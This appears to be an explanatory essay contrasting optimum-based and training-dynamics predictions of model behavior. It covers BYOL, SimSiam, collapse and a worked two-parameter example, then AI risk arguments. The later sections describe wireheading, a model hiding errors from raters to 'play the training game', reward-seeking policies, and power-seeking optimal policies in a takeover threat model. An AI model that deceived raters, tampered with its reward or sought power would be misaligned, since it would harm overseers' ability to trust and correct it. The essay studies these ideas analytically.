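# Predicting what a trained model will do: from the loss's global optimum or from the training dynamics

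## Losses, optima and collapse in self-supervised learning

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes a little at a time to improve the model's score on some measure of success. People often want to predict what the finished model will do, especially whether it will do what its designers wanted. One way, an argument from the optimum, is to identify the behavior that would get the best possible score and assume that training reaches it. Another, an argument from training, is to follow the adjustments from a given starting point, on given data, and work out where they lead. The two predictions often agree. They differ most clearly in non-contrastive self-supervised learning, a branch of image recognition, where a useless model gets the best possible score but training still tends to produce a useful one.

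### Loss, minimum, basin of attraction

The score is usually a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model does, so lower is better. Picture a coffee cart that can stand anywhere along a street one kilometer long. Its position is the only parameter, and the loss is the number of people each day who wanted coffee and did not get it: 40 if the cart stands by the school gate at the 200-meter mark, 10 by the station at 800 meters, 90 on the dead stretch at 400 meters. The owner has no map of these numbers. Each morning she checks whether trade was better a few paces up or down the street and moves the cart a short way in the better direction, further if the difference was large. This is *gradient descent*. The gradient is the slope of the loss at the present position, and every step goes downhill in proportion to it:

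$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Neural network training applies the same rule to millions or billions of parameters at once, estimating the slope at each step from a small batch of examples. One pass through all the data is an *epoch*.

The school gate and the station are both *local minima*, places where any small move increases the loss. The station is also the *global minimum*, or global optimum, because no place on the street has a lower loss. An *equilibrium* is a position that the update rule leaves unchanged. The school gate is a stable equilibrium, since a cart pushed a few meters away rolls back over the following days. The dead stretch at 400 meters is also an equilibrium, because the slope at the top of a hump is zero, but it is unstable, since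 a cart shifted by a meter moves away and does not return. The *basin of attraction* of the school gate is the set of starting points from which the cart ends up there, which is everything below the 400-meter mark.

The cart starts at 100 meters and moves in short steps, so it ends at the school gate. Someone who knew only the loss at every point would wrongly predict that it ends at the station. Very long steps could change where the cart ends, since a 400-meter step clears the hump.

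### Learning from two views of one image

Labeling photographs by hand is slow and expensive, so self-supervised learning trains on the images alone. Each photograph is randomly altered twice, for example by cropping, mirroring, blurring or shifting its colors, to produce two *views* of the same image. An *encoder*, a neural network that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), processes each view, and the loss measures how much the two vectors differ. The hope is that an encoder that produces matching vectors for two altered pictures of the same dog has learned to detect the dog.

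A common measure of agreement is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way. The loss is the negative cosine, so its minimum is −1. An encoder that gives the same output $f(x) = c$ for every image $x$ reaches this minimum, because then $z_1 = z_2 = c$ and $-\cos(z_1, z_2) = -1$.

*Collapse* occurs when an encoder gives every image the same vector. Such an encoder scores −1, but so would an ideal encoder, which would give all views of one image the same vector and different images different vectors. The loss therefore doesn't distinguish the two, even though a constant output requires no knowledge of images. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR add a term that pushes the vectors of different images apart. This rules out a constant output but usually requires large batches, so that each image has enough others to be compared with.

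Researchers use a linear test to find out whether an encoder has learned anything. They freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its vectors using labels, and measure how often the classifier's first guess is right on new images. The usual dataset is ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, so random guessing is right 0.1% of the time.

### BYOL and SimSiam

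In 2020 two groups dropped the pushing-apart term and found that training still worked. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020), the DeepMind paper that introduced the method BYOL, began with an experiment that trained one network to predict the outputs of another, which had random weights and was frozen. The random network's vectors scored 1.4% in the linear test, and the trained network's scored 18.8%. If copying a bad target produces a better network, that network could serve as the next target, and so on. BYOL turns this into a continuous process.

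1. Draw an image and make two views of it.
2. Pass one view through the *online* network. This has an encoder (a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network), a projector that shrinks the encoder's 2,048 numbers to 256, and a small *predictor* that guesses what the other view's vector will be.
3. Pass the other view through the *target* network, which has an encoder and a projector of the same shape with weights of its own, and no predictor.
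4. Scale the guess and the target vector to length one and take the squared distance between them, which works out as $2 - 2\cos$ of the angle.
5. Change the online weights so as to reduce this distance. The target vector counts as a fixed number, so the update ignores how any weights affect it. This is the *stop-gradient*.
6. Move the target weights $\xi$ slightly toward the online weights $\theta$, by $\xi \leftarrow \tau\xi + (1-\tau)\theta$. The factor $\tau$ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1 during training, which makes the target network a slow average of the online network's past. This is the *EMA target*, for exponential moving average.

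The step also runs with the two views swapped. After training, only the online encoder is used. With 1,000 epochs of training, it reached 74.3% in the linear test, compared with 76.5% for a network of the same design trained with labels from the start.

SimSiam is a stripped version from Facebook AI Research. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, removed the slow average. Both views go through one and the same encoder, the predictor sits on one side, the stop-gradient on the other, and the sides then trade places. With $p_1, p_2$ for the predictor's outputs, $z_1, z_2$ for the encoder's, and $D$ for minus the cosine, the loss is

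$$\tfrac{1}{2}D(p_1, \text{stopgrad}(z_2)) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(p_2, \text{stopgrad}(z_1)).$$

After 100 epochs SimSiam scored 67.7%. Both groups then took their recipes apart.

| Method | Recipe | Linear test on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL, 300 epochs | full | 72.5% |
| | no predictor | 0.2% |
| | no EMA: target is the current online network, stop-gradient kept | 0.3% |
| | no EMA, predictor with a higher learning rate | 66.5% |
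| SimSiam, 100 epochs | full | 67.7% |
| | no stop-gradient | 0.1% |
| | no predictor | 0.1% |

The SimSiam run without stop-gradient matters most for forecasting. Stop-gradient changes the direction in which each step moves the weights, but not the value of the loss at any given weights. Chen and He kept the architecture and all other settings identical, so the runs with and without it had the same loss and the same global optimum. Without stop-gradient, the loss fell almost at once to −1 and the outputs became constant, while with it the outputs stayed spread out. Because a run that diverges can also score 0.1% accuracy, Chen and He checked for collapse directly by measuring the standard deviation of each output channel across images. This is zero under collapse and about $1/\sqrt{d}$ for vectors scattered evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions (roughly 0.02 for SimSiam's 2,048). The run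 with stop-gradient stayed near that value.

Without the predictor, training collapses even with the stop-gradient. The loss becomes $\frac{1}{2}D(z_1, \text{stopgrad}(z_2)) + \frac{1}{2}D(z_2, \text{stopgrad}(z_1))$. The first term passes gradient only through $z_1$ and the second only through $z_2$, so their sum has exactly half the gradient of $D(z_1, z_2)$. The stop-gradient therefore only halves the step, and training collapses as it would without it. A predictor with frozen random weights also does badly, at 1.5% accuracy, but in that case the loss stays high and training fails to converge.

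The EMA target turned out to be unnecessary. BYOL's accuracy without it was initially 0.3%, which made it look necessary, but rose to 66.5% when the predictor learned faster than the rest of the network. SimSiam never used an EMA target. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) list the predictor and the stop-gradient as essential and say the EMA target improves accuracy modestly. They use the equations of motion of a small linear network to explain why such methods do not collapse.

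The original papers only partly explained why training avoids collapse. Grill and colleagues observed that the target weights do not move in the direction that would lower the loss, so there is no a priori reason to expect training to end at the loss's minimum. They acknowledged that collapsed equilibria exist, reported that their runs did not end in one, and conjectured that these equilibria are unstable. Chen and He proposed that SimSiam alternates between two sub-problems, but said that this does not explain why collapse is prevented and left the absence of collapse as an empirical observation.

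Training does not always avoid collapse. Li, Efros and Pathak (2022), in *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, trained SimSiam with smaller encoders on the same ImageNet data. Linear-test accuracy was 68.1% for ResNet-50, 30.0% for ResNet-18 and 16.8% for ResNet-34, even though ResNet-34 is larger than ResNet-18. The small models had partially collapsed. Their outputs still varied from image to image, but many output dimensions were constant or redundant. The collapse depended on model size relative to the data, since ResNet-18 did best on a nearest-neighbor version of the test when it trained on just 5% of ImageNet. Across 22 trained models, the loss alone explained 6% of the variation in linear-test accuracy, while the loss and a measure of partial collapse together explained 95%. Training with this recipe therefore avoids the useless optimum within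 a range of model sizes and datasets, but outside that range it can collapse to varying degrees.

### The recipe in current use

These experiments are several years old, but the recipe is still in use. V-JEPA, a family of video models from Meta, uses all of its parts, and *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) traces the family's defense against collapse to BYOL. Training hides large blocks of a video clip, the encoder processes what is left, and a predictor guesses the vectors of the hidden parts. The targets come from an EMA copy of the encoder that processes the whole clip, with a stop-gradient applied to them. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, March 2026), which describes models of up to two billion parameters, states that the setup admits a trivial solution in which the encoder outputs a constant vector. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that, after the video training, 62 hours of unlabeled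 robot recordings were enough for a robot arm to plan and carry out grasping tasks in places new to it.

Such a model can also take shortcuts other than collapsing to a constant. Mur-Labadia and colleagues wanted finer local detail, so they extended the loss from the hidden patches to the visible ones. With the added term at full and constant weight, accuracy at recognizing actions fell from 72.8% to 51.1%. They suggest that the network can satisfy the new term by copying its visible input. They recovered most of the lost accuracy by weighting the term and applying the loss to intermediate layers as well. *MJEPA* (2026) keeps the old safeguards against collapse in a model for sound and video, while *LeVJEPA* (2026) replaces them with a loss whose minimum excludes collapse.

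### Rewards and policies

Many arguments about forecasting concern systems trained on a reward. In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts and a scoring procedure returns a number, the *reward*, where higher is better. A *policy* gives the probability of each available action in each situation. The *optimal policy* has the highest expected reward, so it corresponds to the global minimum of a loss.

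A language model that writes programs might get a reward of 1 whenever a program passes a set of tests. Any policy that always passes is optimal, including one that writes programs that just print the expected answers. *Policy gradient* methods are a common way to train on such a reward. The model produces a sample of programs, the tests score them, and the update makes each sampled program more likely in proportion to its score. The update doesn't directly raise the probability of programs that were never sampled, however well they would have scored.

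Whether a trained system ends up with the policy that its reward ranks highest is therefore the same kind of question as whether SimSiam ends up with a constant output. Someone who saw only the SimSiam loss could reasonably predict that training would produce a model that gives every photograph the same vector. That prediction is right for the run without stop-gradient and wrong for the run with it, though both use the same loss.

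## Why training misses the collapsed optimum: a two-number example

A model with two parameters reproduces the SimSiam result. It collapses under plain gradient descent but usually doesn't when the same loss is trained with a stop-gradient. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver et al., 2025) studies this kind of model, and some of its theorems extend this behavior to linear networks of any size.

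### The model

Suppose someone measures the same quantity twice, and each reading has its own random error. The quantity varies around zero with variance 2, and each error has variance 1. The two readings, $x$ and $y$, correspond to two views of one image. The mean of $x^2$ is $\rho = 3$, and so is the mean of $y^2$. The mean of $xy$ is $\tau = 2$, because the readings share only the quantity itself. (This $\tau$ has nothing to do with BYOL's averaging factor.)

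The encoder multiplies a reading by a number $a$. The predictor multiplies the encoder's output by a number $b$, so $bax$ is its guess at $ay$. The loss is

$$L(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(bax - ay)^2\big] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a^2 + b^2), \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

The second term is *weight decay*, a common penalty that pulls every weight toward zero. Multiplying out the square gives

$$L(a,b) = \tfrac{a^2}{2}\,(3b^2 - 4b + 3) + 0.05\,(a^2 + b^2).$$

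The expression in the first bracket has a minimum of 5/3, at $b = 2/3$. Because it is never zero, the loss is zero only at $a = b = 0$. This global optimum is a collapsed model, since an encoder with $a = 0$ outputs 0 for every reading. Any other value of $a$ only rescales the reading, so a useful encoder here is any with $a \neq 0$.

### Plain gradient descent collapses from every start

With a small learning rate, gradient descent behaves like a continuous flow in which each weight changes at a speed equal to minus its slope. One unit of time corresponds to 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. The two slopes give

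$$\frac{da}{dt} = -a\,(3b^2 - 4b + 3.1), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -a^2(3b - 2) - 0.1\,b.$$

The bracket in the first equation is at least $5/3 + 0.1 \approx 1.77$ whatever the value of $b$, so $a$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-1.77t}$. Starting from $a = b = 0.2$, $a$ falls below 0.001 within three units of time. After that, only weight decay acts on $b$, so $b$ also decays to zero.

Training collapses because the mismatch between guess and target is proportional to $a^2$, so shrinking the encoder removes all of it. Improving the predictor can remove only part of the mismatch, since the two readings differ.

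The same thing happens in linear networks, where matrices $A$ and $B$ replace the numbers $a$ and $b$. Ponce and colleagues prove that plain gradient flow always takes $A$ to zero. Their proof shows that half the squared size of $A$ falls at a rate equal to the mean squared mismatch plus $\lambda$ times the squared size of $A$. Tian and colleagues proved a version of this result in 2021, with extra assumptions that the later proof doesn't need.

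### The same loss with a stop-gradient

With a stop-gradient, the update treats the target $ay$ as a fixed number. The slope for $b$ stays the same, because the target never depended on $b$. The slope for $a$ loses the part that came through the target, which is $a(3 - 2b)$. What remains is

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -a\,(3b^2 - 2b + 0.1), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -a^2(3b - 2) - 0.1\,b.$$

Here is a single step from $a = b = 0.2$ with a learning rate of 0.1:

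| | Plain gradient | Stop-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Slope for $a$ | 0.484 | −0.036 |
| Slope for $b$ | −0.036 | −0.036 |
| $a$ after the step | 0.152 | 0.204 |
| $b$ after the step | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| Loss (0.050 before) | 0.030 | 0.052 |

Both updates start from the same weights and the same loss, but they move the encoder in opposite directions.

The encoder grows under the stop-gradient because the guess is too small. The target is $0.2y$, and the best guess at it from $x$ is $0.2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times x$, or about $0.133x$, but the model's guess is only $0.04x$. Because the update can't shrink the target, it improves the guess by raising both $a$ and $b$. The target uses the same encoder, so it is larger at the next step, and the guess is again too small. Growth slows as $b$ approaches 2/3, the best multiplier for any encoder, and stops when $b$ is slightly below 2/3, where the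 remaining upward push balances weight decay.

The flow also brings the two weights to the same size. The equations imply that $a^2 - b^2$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-0.2t}$, so any initial difference between $a^2$ and $b^2$ disappears. If the weights start equal, they stay equal. Writing $r$ for their common value gives one equation:

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -r\,(\rho r^2 - \tau r + \lambda) = -r\,(3r^2 - 2r + 0.1).$$

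The equilibria are the values of $r$ that make the right-hand side zero. One is $r = 0$, and the quadratic formula gives the others:

$$r = \frac{\tau \pm \sqrt{\tau^2 - 4\rho\lambda}}{2\rho} = \frac{2 \pm \sqrt{2.8}}{6} \approx 0.054 \ \text{ and } \ 0.612.$$

The right-hand side is negative when $r$ is between 0 and 0.054, so $r$ falls to 0. It is positive between 0.054 and 0.612, so $r$ rises to 0.612, and negative above 0.612, so $r$ falls back to 0.612. The states 0 and 0.612 are therefore stable, and the unstable state at 0.054 separates their basins of attraction.

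Starting from $r = 0.2$, $r$ passes 0.4 after about 3.2 units of time and 0.6 after about 7, then settles at 0.612. The loss rises throughout, from 0.05 to 0.17, then to 0.34 and finally to 0.35, because on the line $a = b$ it increases with $r$ everywhere above zero. Starting from $r = 0.04$, the same update makes $r$ collapse toward zero, slowly at first, taking about 16 units of time to halve it.

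Training stops at 0.612 because the terms of the update rule cancel there, even though the point isn't a local minimum of the loss. The slope for $b$ is zero, so the predictor is the best one for that encoder, but the slope for $a$ is about 1.09. Removing the stop-gradient at that point would let plain gradient descent take the encoder to zero.

### Weight decay and the starting point

The collapsed state has the lowest possible loss at every value of $\lambda$, but the result of stop-gradient training changes with $\lambda$ and with the start. These are the outcomes for positive starts with $a = b = r$:

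| Weight decay $\lambda$ | Training collapses if $r$ starts below | Otherwise $r$ ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0.667 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.662 |
| 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.612 |
| 0.2 | 0.123 | 0.544 |
| 0.3 | 0.228 | 0.439 |
| above 1/3 | any value | – |

The run from $r = 0.2$ that succeeded at $\lambda = 0.1$ would collapse at $\lambda = 0.3$. The nonzero equilibria exist only if $\tau^2 \geq 4\rho\lambda$, which here means $\lambda \leq 1/3$. With stronger weight decay, the collapsed state is the only equilibrium.

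Tian and colleagues found the same three equilibria in each independent direction of a linear version of BYOL. Their assumptions include a symmetric predictor and data that vary equally in all directions. In their model, too, stronger weight decay widens the basin of collapse until collapse becomes unavoidable.

Grill and colleagues conjectured that collapsed equilibria are unstable, assuming an optimal predictor. In the two-number model with equal weights, this is true only at $\lambda = 0$. With any positive weight decay, the collapsed state is stable and has a basin of attraction, though in practice that basin may be very small. SimSiam used a weight decay of 0.0001, and at that value the two-number model would collapse only from starts below about 0.00005. A real network's threshold may differ, because these methods scale their outputs to a fixed length and because collapse also depends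 on network size, which the model leaves out.

The weights don't have to start equal. Suppose $a$ is tiny and $b$ is not. Under the stop-gradient equation for $a$, the encoder then grows if $3b^2 - 2b + 0.1$ is negative, which happens when $b$ is between 0.054 and 0.612. When $b$ is below that range, too little signal passes back to the encoder to overcome weight decay, and when $b$ is above it, the guess is too large, so the update shrinks the encoder.

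This test is useful only if $b$ stays roughly constant while $a$ grows or shrinks. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) proves that, near collapse in joint-embedding predictive architectures (the family that includes V-JEPA), the encoder weights change at a rate at most proportional to their size, while the predictor weights change at a rate at most proportional to the square of the encoder weights' size. A test that treats the predictor as fixed therefore stays exact close to collapse, even though training changes both. In the two-number model with weight decay on the encoder only, $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.3$ give an encoder speed of 0.0023 and a predictor speed of 0.00011, about twenty times slower.

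### Could training be minimizing some other function?

One way to rescue the argument from the optimum is to say that stop-gradient training minimizes a different, unwritten loss, whose optimum is the useful model. Along the line $a = b$ such a function does exist. It is

$$V(r) = \tfrac{3}{4}r^4 - \tfrac{2}{3}r^3 + 0.05\,r^2,$$

and the flow on the line is exactly gradient descent on it. Its global minimum is at $r = 0.612$, where $V \approx -0.029$, and the collapsed state is a local minimum at $V = 0$. But this function exists only because any smooth flow in one dimension runs downhill on something. To write it down, one already needs the equation of motion, so it can't help someone who knows only the loss.

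Away from the line, no function has the two stop-gradient slopes as its slopes. A path around a square shows this. It starts at $a = b = 0.2$, raises $a$ to 0.4, then raises $b$ to 0.4, then lowers $a$ back to 0.2, and finally lowers $b$ back to 0.2. If the slopes belonged to a real surface, adding up slope times step along the path would give the change in height, which must be zero because the path ends where it started. The four sides contribute −0.0108, −0.0292, +0.0132 and +0.0028, which add up to −0.024.

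Calculus gives the same result in general. For any smooth function, the slope for $a$ changes with $b$ at the same rate as the slope for $b$ changes with $a$. Here the two rates differ by $\tau a$, which is zero only if the encoder has collapsed or the two views are uncorrelated.

Grill and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that BYOL's training doesn't descend any loss. They compared it to generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other and there is no single loss that both minimize. Ponce and colleagues prove the conjecture for a squared-distance loss with weight decay, assuming the encoder and predictor are smooth networks that end in a linear layer. They show that neither the stop-gradient update nor its EMA version is the gradient of any smooth function, except for special datasets that an arbitrarily small change to the data would remove. The theorem is about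 losses over the weights alone, so it doesn't contradict Chen and He's proposal that SimSiam alternates between two sub-problems, which involves an extra set of variables.

However, training with a stop-gradient can still end at the optimum. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (2026) studies stop-gradient losses for training flow maps, which generative models use to turn noise into data in a few steps. It confirms that these updates aren't the gradient of any objective, and notes that such updates can circle indefinitely. It also gives a condition under which the ordinary loss has one attainable minimizer and the stop-gradient version has that same point as its only stationary point. If training settles at all under that condition, it settles at the optimum. The two-number model can't meet the condition, because its stop-gradient update has nonzero equilibria as well as the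 optimum.

### Larger models

In linear networks, Ponce and colleagues describe the equilibria of both methods exactly, except those where $A$ lacks full rank. The EMA target adds no equilibria, because at equilibrium a moving average equals the thing it averages, but it can change which equilibrium training reaches and how fast. Useful equilibria generally exist when weight decay is small enough.

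They also claim that the equilibria are in general *asymptotically stable*, meaning that training converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough. If so, more training would not slowly turn a useful model into a useless one. The theorem doesn't imply that training will reach a useful equilibrium, since the collapsed one is stable too.

The claim looks too strong as stated. In the two-number model, the equilibrium at 0.054 is unstable. The paper treats one-dimensional input as a special case, but two independent copies of the model, each with its own data, form a model with two-dimensional input. If one copy is at 0.054, the combined state is also unstable. A small change to the data wouldn't make it stable, because small disturbances there grow at a rate of about 0.09 per unit of time. The useful state at 0.612 is stable by direct calculation, so this problem doesn't affect the example.

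Ponce and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulations with one-dimensional input and two-dimensional outputs. They drew $\rho$ between 0 and 3, $\tau$ between −1 and 1, $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 0.1, and starting weights from a normal distribution with variance 1. Every run converged, either to the useful equilibrium or to collapse. With an EMA target, 92.8% reached the useful equilibrium, compared with 82.0% for the stop-gradient alone. These percentages probably leave out some draws, because by the paper's own condition every run must collapse unless $\tau^2 \geq 4\rho\lambda$, which holds for slightly under half of the values in those ranges. They also depend on the starting weights, which were mostly large compared with the unstable equilibrium. Smaller weights would have put more runs in the basin of collapse.

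The same group also trained a video model with V-JEPA's code for 300,000 steps, once with a stop-gradient alone and once with an EMA target. They used a smaller encoder than the original and kept the learning rate constant. In both runs the loss was lowest early in training and then rose, as in the two-number model, but the weights never settled. The constant learning rate probably explains some of the movement, since random batches keep weights moving unless the steps shrink. Still, the stability theorem concerns models at or near an equilibrium, so it doesn't guarantee that these runs are stable. Accuracy at recognizing actions rose at first in both runs, then leveled off with the EMA target and fell late in training with the stop-gradient alone. A useful model can therefore get worse with more training even under a method that avoids collapse.

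Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, tested the effect on image classifiers. Their network learns a vector for each image and each class label, and the loss is the squared distance between an image's vector and its label's vector, so giving everything the same vector brings the loss to zero. They trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for 200 epochs with a small linear layer as the predictor. Without a stop-gradient, accuracy rose and then fell while the loss kept falling, and the label vectors moved steadily closer together. With a stop-gradient, accuracy stayed high, the label vectors stayed apart, and the loss leveled off at a higher value. These were single runs, and Yao and colleagues note that rare collapses could still occur over longer training.

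### What the example refutes

The two-number model shows that training on a loss does not always produce the behavior that scores best on it. At $\lambda = 0.1$, two training runs with the same starting weights, data, and loss can end at 0 and 0.612, so the loss alone does not determine the result. Under the stop-gradient, changing the start from 0.2 to 0.04, or $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.3, also changes the result but does not move the global optimum.

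The example is consistent with the weaker claim that gradient descent tends to find low values of its loss. Under plain descent, predicting from the global optimum gives the right answer in the two-number model from every starting point, and in linear networks of any size. It also gave the right answer for SimSiam without the stop-gradient. The example is therefore no evidence that training generally avoids bad optima or tends toward useful models, since plain descent led to the useless collapsed model.

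The stop-gradient update doesn't try to minimize the loss, so a defender of arguments from the optimum could call the comparison unfair. Ponce and colleagues make a related point, noting that they know of no paper using these methods that claims to minimize such a function. The objection is correct, but it means that a forecaster has to know the update rule before deciding whether the argument from the optimum applies, and the formula for the loss doesn't include that rule. A forecaster who doesn't know the update rule, starting point and settings can infer little about the trained model from the loss.

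How far this applies to other kinds of training depends on their update rules. A plain policy gradient step follows the slope of the expected reward on average, so a system trained that way can't miss its optimum for the reason that BYOL does, though it might miss it for other reasons.

### Four ways to miss an optimum

A trained model can differ from the global optimum of its loss in at least four ways. These call for different predictions, and more than one can occur in a single training run.

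- **The update doesn't descend the loss.** This is the case of BYOL, SimSiam and the two-number model with a stop-gradient. The loss can rise throughout a successful run, so a higher loss doesn't mean that training has failed. A forecast has to come from the equilibria of the update rule and their basins.

- **Descent stalls.** The update goes downhill but gets stuck or becomes too slow, like the coffee cart at the school gate. A model that stalls isn't necessarily better than the optimum. SimSiam with a frozen random predictor didn't collapse, but it was almost useless. Chen and He blamed optimization difficulties for a milder failure, a version without batch normalization in its projector and predictor, which scored 34.6% without collapsing.

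- **Several optima tie.** Training reaches the best possible score, but many models have that score. With $\lambda = 0$ in the two-number model, any state with $a = 0$ has zero loss, and plain descent ends at a value of $b$ that depends on where it started. The tie can also include useful models. Yao and colleagues analyze a simplified version of their classifier in which the vectors move freely, without a network to produce them. If every image belongs clearly to one class, the loss is zero whenever each image's vector matches its label's, whether or not the labels differ from each other. Plain descent takes each label to the average of its own starting vector and those of its $N$ images:

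$$v_i(\infty) = \frac{N\,\bar{u}_i(0) + v_i(0)}{N+1}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector of label $i$ and $\bar{u}_i$ is the average vector of its images. Two classes with different starting averages stay apart, even though merging them would give the same loss. Plain gradient descent easily reaches the optimum, but the optimum doesn't determine which classes end up where.

- **Training stops early.** The update is heading for the optimum, and someone stops it first. Yao and colleagues show how this can produce a useful model by adding a small fraction of ambiguous images that pull toward every class at once. The only equilibria are then collapsed ones, in which all labels share a vector. But images approach their labels quickly, while the labels approach each other at a rate proportional to the ambiguous fraction. If 5% of the images are ambiguous, the labels merge about twenty times more slowly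 than the images fit them. In between, the model classifies well. Real classifiers trained without a stop-gradient on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, followed the same pattern, with accuracy rising quickly and then decaying. In such a case, the argument from the optimum correctly describes where training is heading and still gives the wrong forecast for a model that someone stops at its peak.

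## The case for predicting from the optimum

Many people forecast what advanced AI will do by finding the behavior that scores best on a training objective and working out what a system behaving that way would do. BYOL and SimSiam show that such forecasts can fail completely, but people who reason this way make different claims. Some claim that a trained system will be at or very near the optimum. A more modest claim is that each update moves the system toward better-scoring behavior, so the optimum shows the direction of training even if training never reaches it. The most modest claim is that anyone who proposes a method that would be unsafe at its optimum should explain why it would be safe in practice.

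### Systems that seek reward

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a strong form of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he considered ways to give a machine good values and found reinforcement learning unpromising. He wrote that its methods "typically involve creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal", and that such a system tends toward *wireheading* as it becomes more intelligent. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains that a wireheading system meets its goal by manipulating the signal directly. A weak system can raise its reward only by doing the task, but a more intelligent one might be able to take control of whatever produces the signal.

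The passage assumes that the system's goal will be the reward. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, calls this "nonsense" because in modern methods the reward only controls how strongly each update changes the network. He adds that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of method Bostrom dismissed, became one of the best tools for making language models behave as their developers want.

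Some systems maximize reward directly, as a commenter pointed out under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. Two examples are AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need unlimited computing power, and Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used to look ahead through possible moves. Turner agreed that the point holds for AIXI in theory. These systems search for high-reward actions when they act, so the optimum is a reasonable guide to their behavior, within the limits of their search. A network trained by policy gradient may not do this kind of search, so Bostrom's premise needs a separate argument for such networks.

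### Selection by training

Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, made such an argument in a 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She imagines a company that trains one very capable model on many kinds of tasks. People rate the results, and reinforcement learning trains the model to get higher ratings. The ratings are a proxy reward because they reflect what the raters believe about the work, which can be wrong.

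Suppose the model writes a financial report with an error that the rater would never notice. Pointing out the error may get it a lower rating than hiding it. A model that understands its raters well can find many such cases, and in each one training favors playing to the rater over being honest. Cotra calls this playing the training game. A model could do this because it values ratings for their own sake or because it has some other long-term goal. Her conclusion applies to developers who rely on this kind of training and take no special measures against the problem.

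Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, made the argument briefly in a reply to Turner. He wrote that once a system has a sophisticated understanding of the world, policies that select actions for their expected reward "will tend to outperform" policies that try to complete the task. He therefore usually expects gradient descent to select the reward-seeking policies over time. The two kinds of policy act alike where reward and task agree, but elsewhere the policy that aims at reward scores higher, provided it predicts the reward well. When someone suggested that incomplete exploration might leave a system pursuing the task instead, Christiano answered that this would require a reward perfectly aligned with task completion in practice, which is a very strong condition.

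In the same reply he conceded that policies learned by reinforcement learning are probably not pure optimizers of anything, and that a safety strategy might try to exploit the fact that gradient descent falls short of the optimum. He added that people who work on alignment at AI labs discuss this possibility a great deal.

Neither argument requires training to reach the optimum, but both depend on what the model does during training. Policy gradient learns only from sampled actions, so if no sampled report hides an error, the higher rating for hiding one has no effect on the weights. Christiano's comparison between whole policies shows which one training would favor if the model tried both, but a forecaster still has to ask whether the model would try both.

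### A theorem about most reward functions

Cotra and Christiano argue from flaws in a particular kind of reward. Other researchers ask whether optimal behavior has features in common across almost all rewards, so that a forecaster could predict it without knowing which reward the designers will pick. Their work builds on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue survival, resources and similar things because these help with a wide range of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

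They use *Markov decision processes*, models in which an agent moves among a finite number of states, always knows which state it is in, and collects a reward that depends on the state. For example, a robot can either press its own off switch, which shuts it down permanently, or go through a door to a charging dock and a window, where it can stay at either one forever. Its objective is its average reward per step over an unlimited future.

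Suppose the off state, the dock and the window give rewards of 5, 2 and 1 per step, in some order. The optimal policy is to go to whichever gives 5 and stay there. Of the six ways to assign the rewards, two put the 5 on the off state, and the other four make it optimal to go through the door. If there were nine places to stay behind the door instead of two, going through it would be optimal in nine-tenths of the assignments.

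The proof takes any reward function that makes the off switch the best choice and swaps the rewards of the off state and the dock. The dock now has the highest reward, so the door is the best choice. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many functions make the door the best choice as make the switch the best choice.

In the general theorem, one action leads to a larger set of possible futures than another if its set contains a relabeled copy of the other's. For any choice of reward values, at least as many ways of assigning those values to states favor the action with the larger set as favor the other, provided the agent can't reach those futures by a third route. This version holds however much the agent discounts future reward, but it requires exact symmetries that are hard to find. A version for agents that maximize average reward applies more widely.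 Turner and colleagues use it to show that most reward functions on the states of Pac-Man make it optimal to avoid immediate death, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

They also define a state's *power* as how well an agent could do from there, on average over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

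Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total future reward that an optimal policy collects from state $s$ under the reward function $R$, with each later step discounted by $\gamma$. The formula subtracts the reward for being in $s$, which the agent can't influence, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the expected value of one draw, and the room behind the door has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. Going through the door therefore "seeks power" in this technical sense.

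Turner and colleagues' result covers only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. They acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. They only conjecture that optimal policies would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also note that "most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers usually try to choose a good reward.

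### Replacing optimality with weaker conditions

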